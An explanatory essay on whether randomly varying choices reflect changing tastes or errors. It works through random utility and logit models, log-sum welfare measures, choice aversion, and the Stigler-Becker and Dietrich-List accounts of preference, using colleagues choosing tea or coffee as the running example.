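# Randomly Varying Human Tastes: Part of Welfare or Error to Be Corrected?

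## Two readings of a choice that varies

A person who faces the same options repeatedly does not always choose the same one. Someone may drink tea on most mornings and coffee on the rest, even though both are always available and nothing relevant seems to have changed. This is called *stochastic choice*, which means choosing different options from the same set (the *menu*) on different occasions, with stable frequencies. It is a problem for any theory on which things go well for people when they get what they want, because anyone applying the theory has to decide what the person wanted on the coffee mornings.

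Suppose Ruth and Colin use the same drinks machine at work, and each drinks tea on 70 days out of 100 and coffee on the other 30. Ruth always drinks what she wants that day. Colin wants tea every day but presses the wrong button on 30 of them. If the office removes coffee from the machine, both will get tea every day. Ruth will then get the drink she wants on 70 days instead of 100, while Colin will get his on 100 instead of 70. Their records are identical, so nobody could tell from the records alone that the change would hurt Ruth and help Colin.

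Counting satisfied days this way assumes a *preference-satisfaction view*, on which a person's life goes better the more it satisfies their preferences. Even on that view, the count is a crude measure of *welfare* (how well things go for the person), because it gives a morning when Ruth would slightly rather have had coffee the same weight as a morning when she craves it.

We can refine the count by giving each option a number, called a *reward*. A *fixed reward* is the same on every occasion. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an option in each situation, possibly with probabilities. If a drink scores 1 on days when the person wants it and 0 otherwise, tea averages 0.7 for Ruth and coffee 0.3, while for Colin tea averages 1 and coffee 0. "Always tea" is therefore the best policy for both among policies that ignore what the person wants that day. It satisfies Ruth on about 70 days in 100.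 A machine that matched her frequencies but not her timing, giving her tea with probability 0.7 each morning and coffee otherwise, would satisfy her on only about 58 (0.7 × 70 plus 0.3 × 30). Variety therefore benefits Ruth only if she gets coffee on the mornings when she wants it.

The same difficulty arises in *value learning*, inferring what people want from their behaviour or judgements so that a machine can act on it. A system that has only the two records has no basis for treating Ruth and Colin differently.

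### Preference as a frequency

Variation of this sort is common. Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, a textbook on the mathematical models, reports that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, whether the trials are days or minutes apart. Much earlier, the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak treated such variation as a fact of common experience that experiments confirm. The leading theories of decision at the time assumed that a person either prefers one option to another or is indifferent, and that this does not change. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, listed five ways to deal with the mismatch between these theories and the variation in people's choices.

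One can call every deviation an error by the subject, which is right for Colin. One can also say that the theorist has wrongly treated two different options as the same, which is right for Ruth. A dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes are different options, and perhaps tea on a cold morning and tea on a warm one are too. A third strategy is to read every reversal as indifference, but Davidson and Marschak thought this would make indifference nearly universal. It would also fit neither of the two tea drinkers, since an indifferent person would neither gain nor lose when coffee was no longer available. The remaining two strategies use how often the person chooses each option. Some experimenters had defined indifference as choosing each option half the time. Davidson and Marschak went further and built the probabilities into the axioms of the theory.

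Davidson and Marschak call an option *absolutely preferred* to another if the person always chooses it, and *stochastically preferred* if the person chooses it more than half the time but not always. Ruth and Colin both stochastically prefer tea. Davidson and Marschak also use the frequencies to measure how far apart two options are in utility. A utility function in their sense assigns each option x a number u(x) so that the probability of choosing a over b is at least as high as that of choosing c over d exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d). If someone takes tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over water 60% of the time, the gap between tea and coffee is larger than the gap between coffee and water.

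They saw that this rule fails when one option always wins. People always take six cents over five, and they always take a large sum over nothing, so the rule would absurdly make the two gaps equal. Their theory therefore excludes such pairs, but this does not remove a further worry about welfare. Colin may strongly prefer tea but sometimes choose coffee because his finger slips. On a scale built from frequencies, these slips shrink the distance between tea and coffee, so he appears to favour tea only mildly. Frequencies measure strength of preference only if choices vary more when less is at stake, and whether they do depends on what makes them vary.

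### The random utility model

Most later work writes the variation into the value of the options. A *random utility model* gives each option on the menu a value

U = v + ε,

where v is a fixed part, the same every morning, and ε (epsilon) is a random part that changes from one morning to the next. The person takes the option with the highest U. Tea therefore wins whenever ε(coffee) − ε(tea) is smaller than v(tea) − v(coffee), and the probability of tea is the probability that this happens.

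Suppose that v is 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, and that one morning ε is −0.6 for tea and +0.9 for coffee. The totals are 1.4 and 1.9, so the person drinks coffee. Whether that was the better choice depends on what ε represents. If ε is a *taste shock*, a real but temporary change in what the person wants, then coffee was better that morning by 0.5. If ε is a *decision error*, a slip or misjudgement that changes the choice but not what is good for the person, then tea was better by 1 and choosing coffee was a mistake. Ruth's ε is a taste shock and Colin's is a decision error. The equation and every probability derived from it are the same for both, but the welfare formulas differ.

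To get actual probabilities one has to say how ε behaves. The usual assumption is that the random parts of the different options are independent of one another and all follow an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. (In its standard form the probability of a draw below y is exp(−e^(−y)).) The economist Daniel McFadden made this model practical, and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that among independent random terms with a common distribution this one, and no other, leads to the *logit rule*. Under the logit rule an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value:

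P(tea) = exp(β·v(tea)) / [exp(β·v(tea)) + exp(β·v(coffee))].

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. The higher it is, the less the choices vary, because the spread of ε is proportional to 1/β. Machine learning researchers call the same rule *Boltzmann rationality*.

If v is 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, and β is 0.85, then exp(0.85 × 2) is about 5.47 and exp(0.85 × 1) is about 2.34. The probability of tea is 5.47 / (5.47 + 2.34), or 0.70, which matches the record that Ruth and Colin share. With β at 2, the probability of tea rises to 0.88. With β at 0, the values make no difference and each drink has probability one half.

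Only the product of β and the gap in value affects the probability, so a gap of 2 with β at 0.425 gives the same 70%. Choices from one menu therefore can't show whether someone has a strong preference and chooses erratically or has a mild preference and chooses more steadily. The name "rationality parameter" is also loaded, because it suggests that someone with a low β chooses badly. Colin does, but Ruth has the same β and has never taken the wrong drink.

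The logit rule has a well-known flaw unrelated to welfare. It comes from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the relative odds of two options stay the same when other options are added. McFadden's survey gives the example of a child choosing between a bicycle and a pony. If the two are equally popular and a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, the pony should keep about half of the choices and the bicycles should split the rest. The rule instead gives each option a third. Similarly, if the drinks machine began to offer tea in a red or a blue cup, the rule would predict tea on 82% of mornings instead of 70%. Versions of the random utility model in which similar options share part of their ε avoid this problem but are harder to compute.

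A good fit also does not help to decide between the two readings of ε. Random utility models have testable consequences, such as *regularity*, which means that adding an option to the menu must not make an existing option more likely to be chosen. But Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, point out that behaviour can pass such tests even if no one weighed the options and picked the best, since the model only requires that people choose *as if* they had. Colin will pass as easily as Ruth if his slips are distributed like random draws of ε.

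### Where the random term came from

Part of the confusion is historical, because the random term has changed its meaning more than once while the mathematics stayed much the same.

It began in the psychology of perception. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered an observer who compares pairs of things, such as weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting, and says which is heavier or better. The same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that the inner response to each thing fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined a scale on which the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. His law converts the proportion of judgements that favour one thing over another into the distance between them on that scale. In the simplest case, where the fluctuations are independent and all have the same standard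 deviation, a sample judged better 70% of the time lies about 0.74 of that standard deviation above the other.

Later writers often describe this as a model of perceptual error. Thurstone's own language is more neutral. He wrote that the process "fluctuates" and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The word "error" is natural for judgements of weight, because there is a fact about which cylinder is heavier and the observer sometimes gets it wrong. It is less natural for handwriting. Thurstone mentions that an observer in a generous mood may see more excellence in a sample than usual, and one could argue about whether the mood distorts the judgement or informs it. For a choice between drinks, there is no outside standard at all, and a mood that makes coffee more appealing may be all that wanting coffee amounts to. When the model was extended from weights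 to wants, there was no longer a fact that made a deviation a mistake, but the formula does not reflect this difference.

Marschak brought the idea into economics, first alone and then with H. D. Block in 1960. According to Hess and colleagues, Block and Marschak used random utility to describe a single person whose choices vary over independent repetitions of the same task. Ruth and Colin are in this situation. McFadden, working in the 1970s for an audience interested in totals, reinterpreted the model to describe a population in which tastes differ and each person chooses once. In Access Magazine, he recalls drawing on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to derive choice probabilities from a distribution of tastes, with the probabilities depending on costs and other attributes of the options.

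In this later tradition, ε also includes whatever the analyst cannot observe. Econometricians call it the "error term", though this part of it is the analyst's error rather than the chooser's. A commuter who takes the bus every day for excellent reasons may have a large ε because the survey did not cover those reasons. Hess and colleagues add that data often cannot show whether the randomness comes from the chooser or the researcher, since a misperception by one may look exactly like a mismeasurement by the other. So ε can represent a change in what the chooser wants, a slip by the chooser, or a gap in the analyst's knowledge, and readers of a paper on choice have to check which of these "error" means.

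Strzalecki's textbook makes the distinction that matters for welfare, between shocks that the agent embraces and shocks that produce choices the agent disagrees with. If Ruth and Colin were asked about a morning when they had coffee, Ruth would stand by her choice, while Colin would say he wanted tea.

### One person or many

McFadden felt free to replace one person choosing many times with many people choosing once because the two are, in his words, "formally equivalent". A single subject who draws a new utility function for each choice and then maximises it generates the same probabilities as people drawn at random from a population with fixed but differing utility functions. For economists this was a large part of the appeal, since everyone in the second case is perfectly consistent and the classical theory of the consumer still holds. Thurstone had taken a similar step, from one observer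 judging many times to a group judging once each, but he flagged it as an assumption, which he thought safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group.

The equivalence is enough for forecasting how many cups of tea an office will drink, but it leaves out too much for judging welfare. Imagine an office of 100 people, of whom 70 always want tea and 30 always want coffee. Each day this office drinks what Ruth drinks over 100 days. Taking the coffee away hurts the same 30 people every morning and leaves the other 70 untouched, which raises a question of fairness between people that Ruth's case does not. The remedy also differs. When tastes are fixed, we can serve the right drink if we know who is at the machine. If it is Ruth, we know only that she is more likely to want tea, and we would have to know what sort of morning it is to serve her properly.

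In real populations, people differ from one another and each person's choices also vary. Distinguishing the two requires observing the same person repeatedly, because a survey that records everyone once cannot show whether anyone's choices vary. The puzzle about welfare concerns variation within one person. If a man chooses coffee every day among tea drinkers, his unusual taste gives no reason to doubt that he wants it. Colin's 30 coffees do give such a reason, and Ruth's 30 look exactly like his.

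## Calculate what is at stake under each reading

Taking coffee out of the drinks machine would hurt Ruth and help Colin, but so far we have only counted mornings. To measure the harm and the benefit, we also need to account for how much a person wants a drink on a particular morning. The right measure depends on what ε represents.

All the calculations use the same case, in which β is 1, v(coffee) is 0, and v(tea) is ln(7/3), or about 0.847. The exponentials of these two values are 1 and 7/3, so the logit rule again gives tea a probability of 0.7. Suppose the office is comparing three arrangements. Under free choice, the machine stays as it is. Under "always tea", it serves only tea. Under an imposed coin, the buttons have no effect, and the machine serves tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3.

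### If the random part is taste

Ruth's ε is part of what a drink is worth to her that morning, so she gets v + ε from whichever drink she has. When she chooses freely, she gets the larger of the two totals. Her welfare is the average of that larger total over many mornings, given by the *expected-maximum formula* E[max(v + ε)], where E stands for the average.

With extreme-value random parts the average has a simple form. The larger total falls below some level y only if both totals do. Since the random parts are independent, the probability of this is the product of two separate probabilities:

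exp(−e^(−(y − v(tea)))) × exp(−e^(−(y − v(coffee)))).

Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the product equals

exp(−e^(−(y − L))), where L = ln[exp(v(tea)) + exp(v(coffee))].

This is the distribution of a single ε moved up by L. The larger total therefore averages L plus the mean of ε, which is about 0.577 in the standard form. We can drop that constant, because Ruth gets one drink each morning under every arrangement and the same 0.577 comes with it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, a paper on how people value menus from which they will choose later, remove it at the outset by shifting ε so that its mean is zero. Ruth's welfare under free choice is then

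ln(7/3 + 1) = ln(10/3) = 1.204.

Economists call ln Σ exp(v), where Σ sums over the menu, the *log-sum*. It is the usual welfare measure in the tradition McFadden started. In *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, Rosen and Small (1981) studied how to use such models to judge government programmes, at a time when economists had said little on the subject. To value a new bus line, for instance, an analyst can compute commuters' log-sum with and without the line and divide the difference by the utility of an extra dollar.

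If the machine serves only tea, Ruth gets v(tea) plus a random part that averages zero, so her welfare averages 0.847, a loss of 0.357 per morning. The loss can also be calculated directly from the logit rule. Since P(tea) is exp(v(tea)) divided by the sum of the exponentials, the loss, which is the log-sum minus v(tea), equals −ln P(tea), and −ln 0.7 is 0.357. Under this reading, the more often people already choose an option, the less they lose when it becomes the only one.

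Ruth loses only on the 30 mornings in 100 when she would have had coffee. The extreme-value distribution has the special property that the drink she prefers on a given morning is worth the same on average whether it is coffee or tea, here 1.204. Tea served on a coffee morning is worth about 0.015 to her on average, so she loses an average of 1.189 on each of those mornings.

The imposed coin is even worse. Its result doesn't depend on her mood, so the random part of her taste for the drink she receives averages zero, and her average welfare is 0.7 × 0.847 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.593.

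### If the random part is error

Colin's ε affects which button he presses but not how much the drink is worth to him. A cup of tea is worth 0.847 to him every morning and a cup of coffee 0. His welfare is the value of each drink weighted by the probability that he gets it, Σ v·p. Under free choice this is 0.7 × 0.847 = 0.593. The imposed coin gives him the same drinks at the same rates, so his welfare is still 0.593. If he always gets tea, his welfare is 0.847. He gains 0.847 on each morning when he would have pressed the wrong button, which is 0.254 per morning on average.

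Theorists sometimes call this a Strotz-style formula, after the economist Robert Strotz, who studied people whose later choices do not follow their present preferences. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, presents it alongside the expected-maximum formula and traces it to work by McKelvey and Palfrey on mistakes in games. Ke notes that the two interpretations of ε give different results once we ask what the whole menu is worth.

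Ke's own model describes people, such as some investors, who know roughly how often they make mistakes and how bad those mistakes are, but can't stop making them. Such a person can work out Σ v·p in advance. But improving an option can lower this sum. Suppose the machine's coffee were so bad that v(coffee) was −2. Colin would press the wrong button only about 5% of the time, and his welfare would be 0.691. If the office then bought better beans and raised v(coffee) to −1, his welfare would fall to 0.596, because he would get the coffee, which is still bad, on about 14% of mornings. Ke proves that this can happen in any model of mistakes that includes the logit rule as a special case. It can't happen to Ruth, because raising any v raises the log-sum.

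I think this is better read as a fact about error-prone people than as a reason to doubt the error formula, because an obviously wrong option is easier to avoid than a slightly wrong one.

### Two further explanations

Ruth and Colin do not exhaust the possibilities. Someone may vary their choices because they like variety, or because sticking to the best option takes effort. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a family of models that covers both. In a *perturbed utility* model a person behaves as if picking the probabilities themselves, so as to make

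Σ v·p − c(p)

as large as possible, where c(p) is some nonlinear function of the probabilities. Without c the best plan would be tea every day. If c is higher for lopsided probabilities than for even ones, the best plan is a mixture.

To get the logit rule from this, we can use *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p·ln p.

Entropy is zero when one drink is certain and reaches its maximum for two drinks, ln 2 or 0.693, at fifty-fifty. At 70/30 it is 0.611. Suppose a third colleague, Nadia, likes mixing and values it at H(p), the entropy when she drinks tea with probability p. She then maximises 0.847p + H(p). This total changes with p at the rate 0.847 − ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero when p/(1 − p) is 7/3. So Nadia also drinks tea 70% of the time.

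Nadia's welfare under free choice is 0.593 from the drinks plus 0.611 from the mixing, or 1.204. This equals Ruth's welfare because the largest value of Σ v·p + H(p) always equals the log-sum. Always giving Nadia tea removes the mixing and leaves her with 0.847, the same as Ruth. But the imposed coin gives Nadia the mixture she wanted, so her welfare stays at 1.204, while Ruth's falls to 0.593. This assumes that Nadia doesn't mind who does the mixing. If she enjoys making the choice herself, the coin is worth less to her. Whether many people resemble her is an empirical question.

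Tom, a fourth colleague, finds it tiring to control what he does. Pressing buttons at random takes no effort, but he needs more effort the further his probabilities are from fifty-fifty. One measure of this distance is the *relative entropy* of his choices with respect to a uniform choice, which for two options is ln 2 − H(p). At 70/30 it is 0.082. Tom could make himself press the tea button every morning, but that would take 0.693 in effort and leave him with only 0.154. He does better at 70/30, where he gets 0.593 from the drinks and ends up with 0.511 after subtracting 0.082 for effort.

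Tom and Nadia choose alike because their totals differ only by the constant ln 2, and a constant has no effect on which probabilities are best. It has a large effect on whether they would welcome help. With only tea in the machine, Tom has nothing to control, so he gets the full 0.847. Even the imposed coin helps him a little, since it gives him the same drinks as before without the effort. (If he then had to stop himself walking to the café for coffee, some of the effort would return.)

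### The same record, opposite verdicts

| Why the choices vary | Free choice | Always tea | Imposed 70/30 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste shocks (Ruth) | 1.204 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| Decision errors (Colin) | 0.593 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| Liking for mixing (Nadia) | 1.204 | 0.847 | 1.204 |
| Costly control (Tom) | 0.511 | 0.847 | 0.593 |

The numbers can be compared within a row, but comparing them between rows would require a common scale for different people's welfare, which their choices don't provide.

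All four people have the same record and the same v, and tea has the highest fixed reward for each of them. If tea is imposed, Ruth and Nadia lose 0.357 per morning, while Colin gains 0.254 and Tom gains 0.336. An adviser who knew v exactly would still not know whether to remove the coffee. If unsure which row applies, the adviser would have to weigh these gains and losses by how likely each explanation is.

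As in the count of mornings, copying Ruth's frequencies without their timing serves her worse than tea every day. In the table, free choice gives her 1.204, of which 0.593 comes from the fixed values and 0.611 from having each drink when its ε is high. The coin keeps only the 0.593. Tea every day also loses the 0.611, but it always gives her the drink with the higher average. Mestieri and Norris, in *Equivalent Logit Choice Probabilities from Optimization and Randomization*, find the same gap in a different model. They compare people who optimise under taste shocks with people who randomise subject to a minimum level of utility. Both groups follow the logit rule, but the randomisers are strictly worse off because only the optimisers pick options when the shocks favour them.

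### How much depends on the logit assumption

The direction of the first two verdicts does not depend on the logit rule. If Ruth takes the better drink each morning, she does at least as well on average as she would by always having tea, whatever the distribution of ε. Colin's welfare under free choice is an average of a high v and a low one, so it can't exceed the high one.

The sizes of these gains and losses are less certain. We know from the record that coffee wins on 30 mornings in 100 but not by how much, and the margin of 1.189 comes entirely from the assumed shape of ε. If the difference between the two random parts followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, Ruth's loss from always having tea would be about 0.345 instead of 0.357, and Colin's gain would be 0.285 instead of 0.254. The small changes are reassuring only to the extent that tastes follow some smooth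 bell curve. With the same 70/30 record, Ruth would lose almost nothing if she barely prefers coffee on her coffee mornings, but could lose many times 0.357 if she craves it intensely.

Colin's side has a similar gap. The logit rule assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference between the options' values. Ke describes someone who picks the better option 90% of the time when the two are worth 0 and 1, but only 60% when they are worth 100 and 101. The person loses 1 by choosing wrongly in either case, so we would misjudge the loss if we inferred it from the frequency of mistakes alone. Ke therefore derives the scale of utility from choices between lotteries, and separately estimates how error-prone the person is at each level of utility.

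The unit is also arbitrary. Halving β and doubling v would leave the record unchanged but double the welfare effects of both taste and error. An office can use the table to see which way each person's welfare would change, but not whether 0.357 is trivial or serious.

### A second tea button

Duplicates on the menu, which already spoil the logit rule's forecasts, cause a more awkward problem for the log-sum. Suppose the office adds a second button that dispenses exactly the same tea. Ruth gains nothing from this, since every drink she could have now she could have before. But the log-sum rises from 1.204 to

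ln(1 + 7/3 + 7/3) = ln(17/3) = 1.735.

This supposed gain of 0.531 is larger than her loss from having no coffee. If the office replaced the coffee with the second tea button, the log-sum would be ln(14/3), or 1.540. By this measure, Ruth would be better off with two identical teas than with tea and coffee.

The problem comes from assuming that every item on the menu has its own independent ε. A new item then adds a new draw, and the best of three draws is on average higher than the best of two. But two buttons for the same tea should share one draw. If we give them the same ε, the maximum does not change and Ruth's welfare stays at 1.204. So the objection is to using logit to value changing tastes, not to the idea that Ruth's tastes change. It is still serious in practice, because analysts use the log-sum to value adding items to a menu or removing them.

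Nadia's formula fails in the same way, because it adds welfare when she mixes between two buttons that give her the same drink. Colin's case is less clear. His Σ v·p rises from 0.593 to 0.698 because, with two tea buttons, the logit rule predicts tea on 82% of mornings. If he hits buttons at random when he is distracted, that increase may be right, since a random press is now more likely to land on tea. If he slips because he confuses tea with coffee, a second tea button doesn't help him.

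Adding more duplicates makes the problem worse, because a menu of n identical teas has a log-sum of 0.847 + ln n, which grows without limit. Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that someone who valued menus this way would prefer a large collection of roughly similar things to any single one of them. They also doubt that people always want longer menus, even when the added options are different. They would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to one that also has several awful ones, because choosing takes time and effort and people make mistakes.

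### Charging for the length of the menu

Their response is to subtract a penalty that depends on how many options there are. In their model the value of a menu of n options is

ln Σ exp(v) − κ·ln n,

where κ (kappa) measures *choice aversion*. With κ at 0 this is the ordinary log-sum, and the person welcomes every addition. With κ at 1 the value of tea and coffee together is 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511, which is Tom's welfare under free choice. The two calculations agree because the relative entropy that measures Tom's effort already contains the ln 2. In between, Fudenberg and Strzalecki show, the penalty represents a blend of a desire to randomise and a cost of paying attention.

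Their example of a magazine subscription closely fits Ruth's situation. A reader can subscribe and receive every issue, or decide each time whether to buy. Prices aside, buying single issues lets the reader skip the dull ones, but the reader has to keep deciding. If the reader would skip 30% of issues, the subscription is better when κ is above −ln 0.7 / ln 2, or about 0.51. The same threshold applies when comparing tea every day with a free choice that yields tea 70% of the time. Above it, the person is better off without coffee as an option, because the trouble of deciding outweighs the value of flexibility.

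The penalty solves the problem of duplicates only in part:

| Menu | Value with κ = 0 | Value with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One tea | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Two identical teas | 1.540 | 0.847 |
| Tea and coffee | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| Two identical teas and coffee | 1.735 | 0.636 |
| Tea and two identical coffees | 1.466 | 0.368 |
| Two of each | 1.897 | 0.511 |

When κ is 1, duplicating every item on a menu leaves its value unchanged, whether the menu has one item or several. But adding a second tea to a menu of tea and coffee raises the value from 0.511 to 0.636, and adding a second coffee instead lowers it to 0.368. This is because a person with κ at 1 welcomes a new option only if they would choose it more often than an average item on the enlarged menu. With three items the average share is a third, and each of two teas would get 41% of the choices, but each of two coffees only 23%. No value of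 κ makes all these duplicates neutral, because the penalty depends on the number of items, not on how similar they are.

A more direct remedy is to use a model that accounts for duplicates. Fudenberg and Strzalecki credit Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer with a model in which two items can be perfect substitutes, so that adding one when the other is already available adds no value. If Ruth still drinks tea on 70% of mornings after the second button appears, rather than the 82% that logit predicts, the analyst has good reason to treat the two buttons as one option.

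Choice aversion is best understood as a claim about people, some of whom may find long menus a burden. The drinks record can't be used to test this claim, because the penalty is the same whichever drink the person takes, so every value of κ predicts 70% tea. To estimate κ, one has to observe people choosing between menus.

With κ at 0, the model also implies that a person prefers to make decisions early, even when the consequences come later, which fits Ruth badly. This preference arises because the model attaches a random term to each act of choosing, whether or not the choice has any consequences that day. If Ruth chose Friday's drink on Monday, Monday's random terms would count as a benefit to her. But variety is good for her because she can match her drink to her mood, and on Monday she doesn't know Friday's mood, so she has good reason to wait. Fudenberg and Strzalecki consider attaching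 the random term only to what people consume. People then at least weakly prefer later choices and larger menus, but if they know their future tastes from the start, their advance decisions have no randomness, which Fudenberg and Strzalecki find implausible. For Ruth, the log-sum is a fair measure of the value of choosing if she chooses just before she drinks and the analyst counts each distinct drink once.

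## Decide whether one fixed utility function can describe changing tastes

The log-sum counts Ruth's coffee mornings as a benefit, even though part of her utility, v, never changes. This is consistent because a fixed utility function can assign a value to each drink together with the state she is in. The same drink in the same state always has the same value, but tea can be worth more on some mornings than on others because her state changes. The result can look inconsistent if we confuse this with the claim that each drink has the same value every morning, which would make the drink with the highest value always best.

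### A constant function and a varying drink

Suppose Ruth's state each morning is a craving for either tea or coffee, and she craves tea on 70% of days. Her utility, u(drink, craving), is 1 when the drink matches the craving and 0 otherwise.

| | Craves tea (70 days) | Craves coffee (30 days) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

This function never changes, yet the best policy varies the drink and earns 1 every day. The last column holds the same averages as the first count of mornings, and by those averages tea every day is best. They correctly measure how good each drink is when nothing else is known about the morning, but they leave out the information that makes varying the drink worthwhile. Choosing the best drink in each state and then averaging gives E[max u] = 1, while averaging first and then choosing gives max E[u] = 0.7, so knowing the craving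 is worth 0.3.

Partial knowledge closes part of the gap. Suppose 60 mornings in 100 are cold, and Ruth craves tea on 54 of those but on only 16 of the 40 warm ones. A machine with a thermometer can serve tea in the cold and coffee in the warmth, and it will be right on 54 + 24 = 78 mornings. If she craved tea on most warm mornings too, the thermometer would be useless, because the machine would serve tea whatever the reading. (A system that must learn from her choices without observing her state has a harder task.)

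The random utility model already contains a function of this kind. If v is the average value of each drink, then ε is +0.3 for tea and −0.3 for coffee on tea days, and −0.7 for tea and +0.7 for coffee on coffee days. These random parts are neither independent nor extreme-value, but they still account for how each drink's value varies around its average. Someone who can't see the state will see changes in a state-dependent utility as taste shocks.

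Colin has states too, such as being distracted, but they don't change what a drink is worth to him. So a fixed utility function describes both colleagues, and they differ in whether the state affects the drink's value or only the choice.

Like the first count of mornings, the table gives every craving the same weight, which we can't confirm from Ruth's choices. If a match on a coffee day were worth 3 instead of 1, she would still choose the same drinks. But coffee would now average 0.9 against 0.7 for tea, so "always coffee" would be the best policy that ignores her state, even though she chooses coffee on only 30 days in 100. To learn the weights, we would need a choice that trades one state against another, such as whether she would give up her tea on two tea days to keep her coffee on one coffee day.

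### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

A constant function of this kind can cover much more than moods. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) try to explain apparent changes of taste while holding tastes fixed. On their unusual reading of the title, there is no disputing about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, tastes stay where they are and are the same for everyone. Their claim is stronger than Ruth needs, since they also hold that tastes differ little between people.

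Stigler and Becker start from the idea that people want market goods for the results they can get from them. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may prefer drinking coffee to drinking tea, while a merchant may prefer stocking one to stocking the other. Stigler and Becker call these results *commodities*. A household produces commodities from goods, time and skill, and its unchanging utility function ranges over them. Its behaviour changes when producing a commodity takes more or less money or time.

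Stigler and Becker's example of a good habit is music. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it becomes. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds up a stock of skill, which they call music capital, so that an hour of listening later produces more appreciation. If it produces twice as much, each unit of appreciation takes half as many hours. Listeners consume more because appreciation takes less time, though their taste for it has not changed.

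Heroin works in the opposite direction. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces how much later doses produce. Suppose that one dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and only 5 after a year. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses instead of one. The user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though their taste for euphoria hasn't changed. This happens only if demand for euphoria is *inelastic*, meaning that people reduce their consumption little when the price rises. Stigler and Becker therefore treat inelastic demand as the cause of addiction, while the usual view treats it as a result.

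They also conclude that a user who correctly foresaw all these effects and took heroin anyway has higher utility than if someone had prevented it. This follows from their model only because they assume that the user made no mistake and that one function measures the user's good before and after the addiction. Anyone who doubts either assumption can accept their account of how consumption grows and still reject their conclusion about welfare.

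For Ruth, the commodities might be comfort and alertness. After a bad night, coffee increases her alertness more than usual, so she chooses it even though her liking for alertness has not changed. The theory fits her less well than someone whose coffee drinking grows over ten years, because Stigler and Becker set out to explain widespread or persistent behaviour, and the stocks in their examples build up or run down with long exposure. One could add a stock that changes faster, so that yesterday's coffee makes today's less rewarding. The theory would then at least predict that she seldom chooses coffee two mornings in a row.

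### When hidden states explain too much

With enough added states, one fixed utility function can fit any record of choices. For each morning, we can define a state called "craving the drink that was chosen" and let u be 1 if the drink matches the craving and 0 otherwise. This function fits Ruth perfectly. It also fits Colin, whose finger slipped, by treating his slip as a momentary craving for coffee, and it fits a machine that picks drinks at random. Because no possible record could count against the function, its good fit is no evidence that anyone wanted the coffee.

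Stigler and Becker make the same complaint about their opponents. They argue that changing tastes let a theorist explain anything, and that economists have used them as a crutch when their analysis failed. They admit that nobody can prove their own hypothesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its results. Prices and incomes are subject to constraints such as the law of demand, by which people buy less of a thing when its price rises, so an explanation based on prices can turn out to be wrong. For instance, their model implies that a tax will reduce an addict's consumption only a little if the addiction is harmful in their sense (past use makes the commodity more expensive to produce), and a good deal if it is beneficial.

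This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that tastes never change. The heroin example relies on an unobserved commodity, an unobserved stock and an assumption about demand. It may be simpler to suppose that the drug has changed what the user wants, and heroin's direct action on the brain gives this explanation some independent support.

We should include a state in the utility function if we can measure it without looking at the choice it is meant to explain, or if it predicts further choices. Ruth's hours of sleep would qualify if she reliably drank coffee after short nights. A "coffee mood" inferred from her drinking coffee would qualify only if, unlike Colin's slip, it also predicted a further choice, such as ordering coffee at a café an hour later.

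Even a measurable state may not affect how good a drink is for Colin. If he tends to press the wrong button when he is on the phone, a record of his calls will predict very well when he gets coffee, but being on the phone doesn't make coffee better for him. Prediction can establish that a state is real and influences choice, but we need further evidence to show that the state changes what is good for the person.

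Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, meet a similar problem. They want to explain how preferences can change when a person has learned nothing new, as when someone survives a plane crash and abandons business for charity. In their model each option has several dimensions, and only some of these are *motivationally salient* at a given time, which means that they influence what the person prefers. The utility of an option x is

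u(x) = Σ v_j(x_j),

where the sum covers only the salient dimensions and v_j is the value that the person assigns to the option's position x_j on dimension j. The functions v_j stay fixed while the set of salient dimensions changes. If taste contributes 3 for tea and 1 for coffee, Ruth prefers tea when only taste is salient. If stimulation contributes 1 for tea and 4 for coffee, then coffee wins by 5 to 4 once stimulation becomes salient as well.

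With k dimensions there are 2^k possible sets of salient dimensions, and each could come with its own unrelated preferences, but Dietrich and List's model needs only k value functions. Their representation depends on two conditions. A person must be indifferent between options that are alike on every salient dimension, and when new dimensions become salient, their preference between two options can change only if the options differ on those dimensions. Dietrich and List point out two ways to read these conditions. If salience is a psychological fact, such as a feature of how someone perceives or imagines the options, the conditions are claims that experiments could refute. If the theorist assigns salience so that the conditions hold, they are rules for describing behaviour. We could learn something about Ruth that we didn't already know from her record only if we take the first reading.

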